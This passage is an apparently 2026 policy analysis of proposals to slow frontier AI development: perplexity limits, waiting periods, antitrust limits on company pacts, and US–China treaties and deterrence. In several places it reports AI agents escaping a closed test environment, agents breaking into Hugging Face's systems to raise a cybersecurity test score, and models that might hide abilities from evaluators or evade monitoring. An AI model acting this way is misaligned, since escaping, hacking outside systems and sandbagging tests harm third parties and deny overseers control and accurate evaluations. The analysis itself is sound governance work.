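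There may be little time to choose a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The steeper line is based on only a few models, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

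On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their description of perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment.

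Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far. But publishing the numbers was a real concession, since it showed competitors where the company stood, which they need to know to negotiate over those numbers.

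Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute as a metric to limit, because it still falls when a company uses a more efficient method to build a better model without more compute. An employee of METR, speaking personally, made this point in a discussion that Mowshowitz (2026) collects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In the same discussion, Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

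Comparing models from different companies is harder, because the loss depends on the test text and on how each company divides it into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's software divides the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's test text was its own code, which it is unlikely to share with its rivals.

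Nobody knows in advance which capabilities will appear at which loss. Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted where capabilities would fall on OpenAI's graph. Developers could therefore agree not to train models below a loss of 0.70, then find that dangerous capabilities had already appeared at 0.72.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and offered to work on shared measures, with the aim of avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

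The most serious problem is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing programs and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability index. A column by 极客慢生活 on Sina Finance (2026) adds the models' losses.

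| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but they are 22 points apart, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the rate Epoch AI measures. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, where pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. These examples are from a period when most progress came from the second stage. Pretraining has improved quickly again since early 2026, so a limit on loss would restrain progress more now than in 2024.

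Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily cheat by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed as capable as before. His third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models whose aims differ from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

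Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because any limit its rival proposes could favor that rival. But the scores in the table are for OpenAI's models, and the loss figures come from OpenAI. The evidence is weakest in its capability scores, which come from Anthropic's private version of the index. Epoch AI's public index puts o1 at about 143 and o3 at 147, which is close enough for the argument to hold.

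Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose three measures each miss 30% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. If crossing any one limit means stopping, only 2.7% of dangerous models get past all three. But if each measure also wrongly stops 10% of safe models, the combined rule stops about 27% of them, which companies will resent. Adding measures would help much less if a model could defeat several at once by hiding its abilities during testing.

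### How effort moves around a limit

A company usually divides its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning so that a little more would be equally useful in either. If an agreement limits pretraining compute, the company will spend any compute beyond the limit on reinforcement learning instead.

How much capability the company loses depends on how well one stage can replace the other. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and would normally put 50 into each stage, but an agreement caps pretraining at 25. If capability is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, either stage can largely make up for the other. If capability is the square root of their product, each stage is of little use without the other. The table compares the company's capability with and without the cap.

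| Total compute | Stages can replace each other | Each stage needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 3% lower | 13% lower |
| 200 units | 9% lower | 34% lower |

Real training is probably somewhere in between. Reinforcement learning has to start from a pretrained model, but o3 shows how much it can add to roughly the same starting point. It is also an inefficient substitute for pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model in pretraining can learn from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives one bit of information, such as whether its program worked.

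Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. He gives the example of a model called Beam, whose developer used 6,144 chips for under four weeks of pretraining, then about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks of reinforcement learning. Much of the industry could therefore shift its effort to reinforcement learning without having to learn anything new.

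Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that researchers could also use the time under a limit to look for better training methods. When the limit rose, their next model could improve in one large jump. A limit on the finished model's capability would cover both stages, but it would bring back the problems of measuring capability.

### A waiting period

Amodei's outline for legislation would require a company that trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The rule would apply directly to the feedback loop and give testers a fixed period to find problems before the model's mistakes could affect its successor. (For the rest of his plan, see "Agreement among companies".)

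Suppose the first new model takes 180 days to build, and each generation doubles the speed of research once the company starts using it. While the company waits to use a new model, it keeps using its older ones.

| Generation | Finished without a wait | Finished with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| 2 | Day 270 | Day 315 |
| 3 | Day 315 | Day 405 |
| 4 | Day 338 | Day 450 |
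| 5 | Day 349 | Day 495 |

With the wait, the time between the first and fifth generations rises from 169 days to 315. But the wait only delays the acceleration, because the older models are also getting faster. In this example, the company would finish six more generations in the 90 days after the fifth. A ban on training a successor until the wait was over would be a much stronger limit than the one Amodei describes, because the company could complete only about four generations a year, however fast its AI worked.

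A number of days makes a good focal point because everyone can count them, but the phrase "much stronger" does not. If it meant ten points on a capability index, a company could build a series of models nine points apart and never wait. The rule could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. Kaplan suggests that his measures could support Amodei's proposal. This would be easier than using them to set a permanent ceiling, since a wrong reading would delay a company by three months at most.

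The rule would also need a clear starting date, because a company can keep adding reinforcement learning to a model and claim that training isn't finished. The first day employees can use the model would be harder to dispute. Outsiders would still need the company's internal records to know whether the model was helping with research (see "Verification and the time left to respond to cheating").

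If an agreement made every company wait the same number of days before using a new model for research, the leader would lose the most progress, because its newest model would have sped up research the most. A rival outside the agreement would not have to wait and could use the delays to catch up.

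## Agreement among companies

On 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) publicly supported slowing down AI development. Each company could have slowed its own work that day without anyone's permission, but had reasons not to. A firm agreement with the others would remove some of those reasons.

### Why companies do not slow down alone

Frontier developers depend on investors, who expect growth. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The company raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI put off its own share sale until it could "make confident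 safety decisions", but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

A slower company could also lose customers and staff. Customers who pay by the month can easily switch to a better model. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that rivals offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models would have another reason to leave.

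Companies also know little about their rivals' unreleased models. Suppose a company's best product is three months ahead of its rival's, and the company has no better unreleased model. It might think it could give up two of those months and still lead. But if the rival has an unreleased model four months better than the one it sells, the company is already a month behind.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Some leaders also saw no point in a pause. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

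### What competition law forbids

Companies could reassure one another by agreeing to slow down together, but the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among these, and Felstead points out that a joint pause closely resembles one, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

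Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general.

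The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. The table compares a pause required by law with three versions of the scheme.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Assurance that rivals will pause |
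|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Very little |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Unclear, because one company's failed test restricts another's output | Some |
| The companies sign a joint agreement | High, because a court might condemn it *per se* | Strong, if they can check compliance |
| A statute requires companies to stop | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Strong within one country |

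A voluntary pause can work only if it has firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, compliance checks and penalties. Each of these is also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They alleged that the companies had agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow AI development, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Their lawyers built the complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

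Those statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, since the executives endorsed a general idea without settling on a date or a limit. Even so, the suit gives executives a reason to say less about their intentions, which rivals need to know before they can trust one another. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

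### What a government could permit or require

Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. They may both be right, because some joint work carries much less legal risk than the rest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Sharing a method for testing models does not limit output, but agreeing on how fast to improve them probably does.

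The mildest remedy is official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors on 23 February, according to a submission by the Mercatus Center. In March, Felstead suggested in Lawfare that the two agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. One expert doubted that the agencies may weigh safety against competition, given the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers.

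An antitrust exemption would protect companies better, but the Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for one as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

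*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. But Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude to stifle competition. This fear is reasonable for a broad exemption, since companies allowed to agree on when to release models could use the agreement to avoid competing on price or quality.

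Congress could instead require developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It would largely remove the antitrust problem and the need to trust domestic rivals.

### The steps companies took in 2026

By the end of July, OpenAI had already paused training once. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

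That month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Senior people at rival companies could now see that their counterparts shared their concern, which is useful in an assurance game, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to. But the letter asked for the means to slow down later and did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

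In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown. Progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

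1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law requires it.
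3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators. Three rival leaders backed Amodei within nine hours of the essay's publication, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. Company leaders had now publicly endorsed the employees' request, but none said how much they would slow down.

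Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Suppose the lead is four months, the estimate that Chan and colleagues cite for open-weight models. If the leaders slow to half speed and the followers keep their pace, the followers catch up after eight months. If the leaders slow to three-quarters speed, it takes 16 months. Either way, the leaders have delayed their own progress by only four months when the followers catch up. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", so his plan needs a larger lead, slower followers or an agreement with China.

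Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time later in September, after its agents escaped again (see "What an agreement could limit"). The pause shows that a company can stop alone for a while, despite the cost. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since it could be liable if its agents attacked other companies. In an intelligence explosion, far more of the harm would fall on outsiders, so a company would have less reason to stop alone.

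On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

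- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". The Accord brought in companies that had done less to support a slowdown and gave all six a forum with the president's approval. That approval might make federal prosecutors less likely to object to the meetings, but it does not protect the companies from private lawsuits or state attorneys general.

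On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

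Later that month, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The plan includes the waiting period (see "What an agreement could limit") and would let the government block risky training. Since September, he had moved from wanting the government to help companies coordinate to asking it to impose rules on them.

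| Step | Effect on speed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | None yet; its signatories want tools for slowing down | Nobody |
| Amodei's September plan | Would limit speed, but so far only adds checks | Anthropic, by its own promise to admit evaluators |
| OpenAI's September pause | Stopped work on its strongest models for a time | Nobody else, and OpenAI could end it at will |
| White House Accord | None; adds checks | Six companies, by promise but not by law |
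| Paris Call | None; adds checks | Its signatories, by promise |
| Amodei's November outline | Would limit speed and add checks | Nobody, unless Congress passes it |

By early December, rival companies had jointly promised only to let evaluators check them. This could still help them slow AI development later, because a company that does so can prove that it has stopped.

### Conditional commitments

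A company that fears being the only one to stop can make a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if others do. Anthropic came close to making one in mid-2026. Felstead quotes it as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but rivals can learn from it how they could get Anthropic to slow down or pause.

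A company's commitment to hold back if its rivals do has to specify which rivals must join, what they must stop doing, what starts and ends the restraint, and who decides whether the conditions have been met. The companies also need a way to check on one another. Anthropic wants several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. This requirement makes the offer safer for Anthropic but harder to take up, because American companies could not meet it by themselves.

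Even companies that all want to slow down may fail to do so if each waits for someone else to go first. Suppose five companies each say how many of the others must slow down before they will. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first company starts and the rest follow one by one. If the first company's number is 1 instead of 0, nobody starts, even though all five would slow down if the others did.

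The companies could solve this by signing promises that all take effect on the same day. But a formal agreement between competitors carries the greatest antitrust risk. A government could avoid that risk by ordering all five to start together.

A company that plans to cheat can make the same conditional commitment as a sincere one, because neither has to give anything up until the others accept. Rivals can learn more about a company's intentions from whether it helps to make the conditions achievable, for example by letting outsiders inspect its training.

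### The race to the top

Amodei also tries to influence rivals without an agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

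After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, six companies had accepted some form of outside evaluation in the White House Accord.

A race to the top works best for practices that put a company at little disadvantage and appeal to recruits. It is less suited to slowing down, because a company that slows down may lose the lead, and Amodei says the approach works best for a leader. A conditional commitment works better for steps that would put a company at a large disadvantage if it acted alone, such as a pause, because the company doesn't have to act unless its rivals join. But the commitment has no effect until they do, whereas a good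 example can spread one company at a time.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate" and argues that this makes the bargain poor. Suppose each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. If Anthropic's competition brings dangerous AI forward by a year, its good example has to cut everyone's risk by a tenth to make up for the lost time.

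Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He replies that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that the world is safer than it would be without the company. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but Mowshowitz's objection has become stronger as the company has taken the lead, because rivals now have to match its pace. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic could therefore slow down somewhat and keep part of its influence.

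### Doubts about the companies' motives

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, suspects the companies of seeking regulatory capture (shaping regulation to serve themselves). On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick.

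Sacks's challenge is a poor test of sincerity, because a company in an assurance game would refuse to stop alone even if it sincerely wanted everyone to stop. The challenge also leaves the companies few options, because the administration he advises opposes the exemption that would let them slow down together. They have since done some of what he asked. For example, OpenAI paused training and Anthropic let evaluators in.

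Suspicion of large companies' motives for supporting regulation is more reasonable for some rules than for others. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 10% for one with $100 million. Large companies might welcome such a rule because it burdens small rivals more, although a law could exempt small developers. Support for a waiting period is less suspect when it comes from the leader, since the leader would lose the most from it.

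Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the industry should not regulate itself. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf would prefer stronger FTC enforcement and more liability for the harm AI products cause.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers pay them equally well, they may not be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

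METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company may have crossed its own threshold for automated research months before announcing it. But Anthropic chose what to redact from METR's evidence, which a public regulator might not have allowed. A government could strengthen the evaluators by guaranteeing their access, paying them from a levy on all AI companies, and barring them from working for those companies for some years afterwards.

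Company leaders now agree with Karpf that governments should have the final say. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* rejects leaving decisions about the pace of AI to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Amodei's November outline would also put limits into law, let states set stricter ones, and keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. Karpf's warning still applies to the details of these rules, because the companies know far more about their models than the legislators who would write them.

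### Rules that bind only the careful

Voluntary rules attract the companies that already take the danger seriously, and the others can use the slowdown to catch up. Suppose three careful developers and one careless one are each equally likely to be first to automate AI research, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a careful developer is first and 20% if the careless one is. The overall risk is then 8.75%.

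Now suppose the three careful developers slow down, which makes the careless one twice as likely to be first as any of them. Its chance of winning rises from 25% to 40%, and the overall risk rises to 11%. To bring it back to 8.75%, the careful developers would have to use the extra time to cut their own risk from 5% to 1.25%. A small slowdown that supports very productive safety research could be worthwhile, but a long one probably would not be.

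Companies can reduce the problem by bringing more developers into an agreement, though they may have to weaken its terms to do so. The White House Accord includes xAI and Meta, but it sets no limit on the speed of development. Some voluntary measures are useful even if careless companies ignore them. For example, an evaluator embedded in a laboratory who discovers that a model is trying to escape makes that laboratory safer without helping a rival catch up.

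A law could also bind the careless developer if that developer worked in the country that passed it. If the careless developer were in China, an American law would slow only the other three, and the risk would be 11%, the same as under a voluntary slowdown (see "Agreement among states").

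## Agreement among states

Neither American nor Chinese law can restrain a careless developer in the other country. Each government would have to restrain its own companies, and each would want to know that the other was doing the same.

### Why states are harder to restrain than companies

A government can punish a company that breaks an agreement, but nobody has that authority over the United States or China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states without a higher authority to protect them put their own strength first, even if they do not want to dominate anyone.

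States also have more to lose than companies, because a state that falls behind could lose its ability to defend itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI that could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a defence that stopped the rival from striking back. The rival could then no longer deter an attack. Nobody knows whether AI will be able to do this, but a government might race out of fear that it will.

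A government that restrains its own companies may also lose its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less and less left to copy. Gan takes both durations from an AI Futures Project scenario, so they illustrate the effect and do not measure China's real position.

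A safety rule that only one country adopts can make the world less safe. In Gan's model, making companies wait before they use new models for research lowers the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the global risk if the follower keeps racing. The delay slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at a dangerous stage. Amodei's proposed waiting period is such a rule, so it would work much better if China adopted it too.

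States have one advantage over companies because only two states have to agree at the start. Each can then use its laws to make its own companies comply.

### A treaty against premature superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as they could. Its rules for training depend on how much computing a new model takes:

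- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, nobody may train it.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, developers are free to train what they like.

The upper limit is far below the computing power used to train frontier models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

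The member states would enforce the limits by finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and giving inspectors access to the data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. The Horinger data centre in China could perform 10^24 in under nine hours, so a single hidden site of that size could defeat the treaty.

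The treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues regret this ban but consider it necessary because, on past trends, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold a year. A single discovery can bring as much progress as two ordinary years. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

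The members would first use export controls and economic sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. They would lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years and a globally monitored development project was in place (see "Steering an intelligence explosion that is not prevented").

The treaty depends on both governments believing that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues accept that neither was worried enough in 2025, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding stricter terms as support grows. They admit that the treaty would give up the American lead and many benefits of AI, and that inspectors might learn secrets. Because the treaty leaves the chips in existence, a country that openly broke it could move quickly.

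The delay since 2025 also means that a treaty signed now would need more intrusive inspections than the draft describes. The draft mainly controls training, but Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments will also have to control how people run it. Anthropic's figure of 26% of its research and development work suggests that this point is near.

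### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

States might be able to restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, each state refrains from trying to dominate through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt a training run or, if that failed, bomb the data centre.

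Deterrence requires a state to see a rival's dangerous project in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to risk retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their threats more predictable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, opening data centres to some scrutiny, and building them far from cities. As a precedent, they point to the early 1960s, when the United States seriously discussed a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear weapons programme.

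Nuclear deterrence works because even a small chance of retaliation is terrible enough to deter. Sabotage is a much milder punishment, since the state mainly loses its project. If a state would gain 1 from success and lose 0.5 from sabotage, the threat deters it only if it thinks sabotage is more than 67% likely. If it would gain 10 from success, the figure rises to 95%. The threat is therefore weakest against a state that expects superintelligence to bring it overwhelming power.

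False alarms are also dangerous. If each of two states has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to make a breakthrough, the chance of at least one such mistake within five years is 40%. A state that responded by attacking a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Software progress leaves few outward signs, which makes both missed breakthroughs and false alarms more likely.

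Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI states. If so, the threat has not deterred American companies from openly automating their research. It may be more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement, which is roughly how the draft treaty uses it. A state would then be responding to a violation of a rule both sides had accepted, rather than to its own guess about the other's intentions.

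### A leader that promises restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a scenario in which the United States gets far ahead in AI. Its rivals might attack to avoid being at its mercy. To prevent an attack, the United States would try to convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could.

Patell and Guest consider two ways a country could convince others that it will keep a promise not to threaten them. One is a costly signal, such as a public pledge that would damage the country's reputation if broken. The other is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the threatening action very difficult or impossible. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave.

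The promise can help even if it leaves some doubt. A rival might think there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would be that country, and a 40% chance that it would then use that power against the rival. The combined probability is 10%. If the American promise lowers the last figure to 20%, the combined probability falls to 5%, which may be low enough that a preventive war does not seem worth the risk.

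Patell and Guest find that a rival is much harder to reassure if it is certain the United States will gain such power. A penalty that matters today may be trivial to a country that dominates the world, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait until the country is dominant, and then break it. The government may also change. If each presidential election had a 20% chance of producing an aggressive leader, three elections would have a 49% chance of producing at least one.

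A company's promise might not reassure anyone. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. China may therefore hold the US government responsible for what American companies build.

Promises of restraint reduce the risk of war without requiring anyone to slow down, so they do little about the risk of losing control of the AI. China would still have to trust American engineers to make the technology safe. But such promises could support an agreement to slow down, because a state that fears its rival less has less reason to race.

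### A negotiated pause and restart

In Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They continue to develop AI until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, then pause until 2040. According to Gan, each side declares its computing power during the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place at audited sites. Researchers also have to work in the open.

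Plan A would require less of countries than the draft treaty, since they would gain the benefits of expert-level AI and know when the pause was due to end. But they would pause much closer to the danger, because by 2035 each side would have AI that could do the work of its best researchers, and a country that cheated might only need to put that AI to work in secret.

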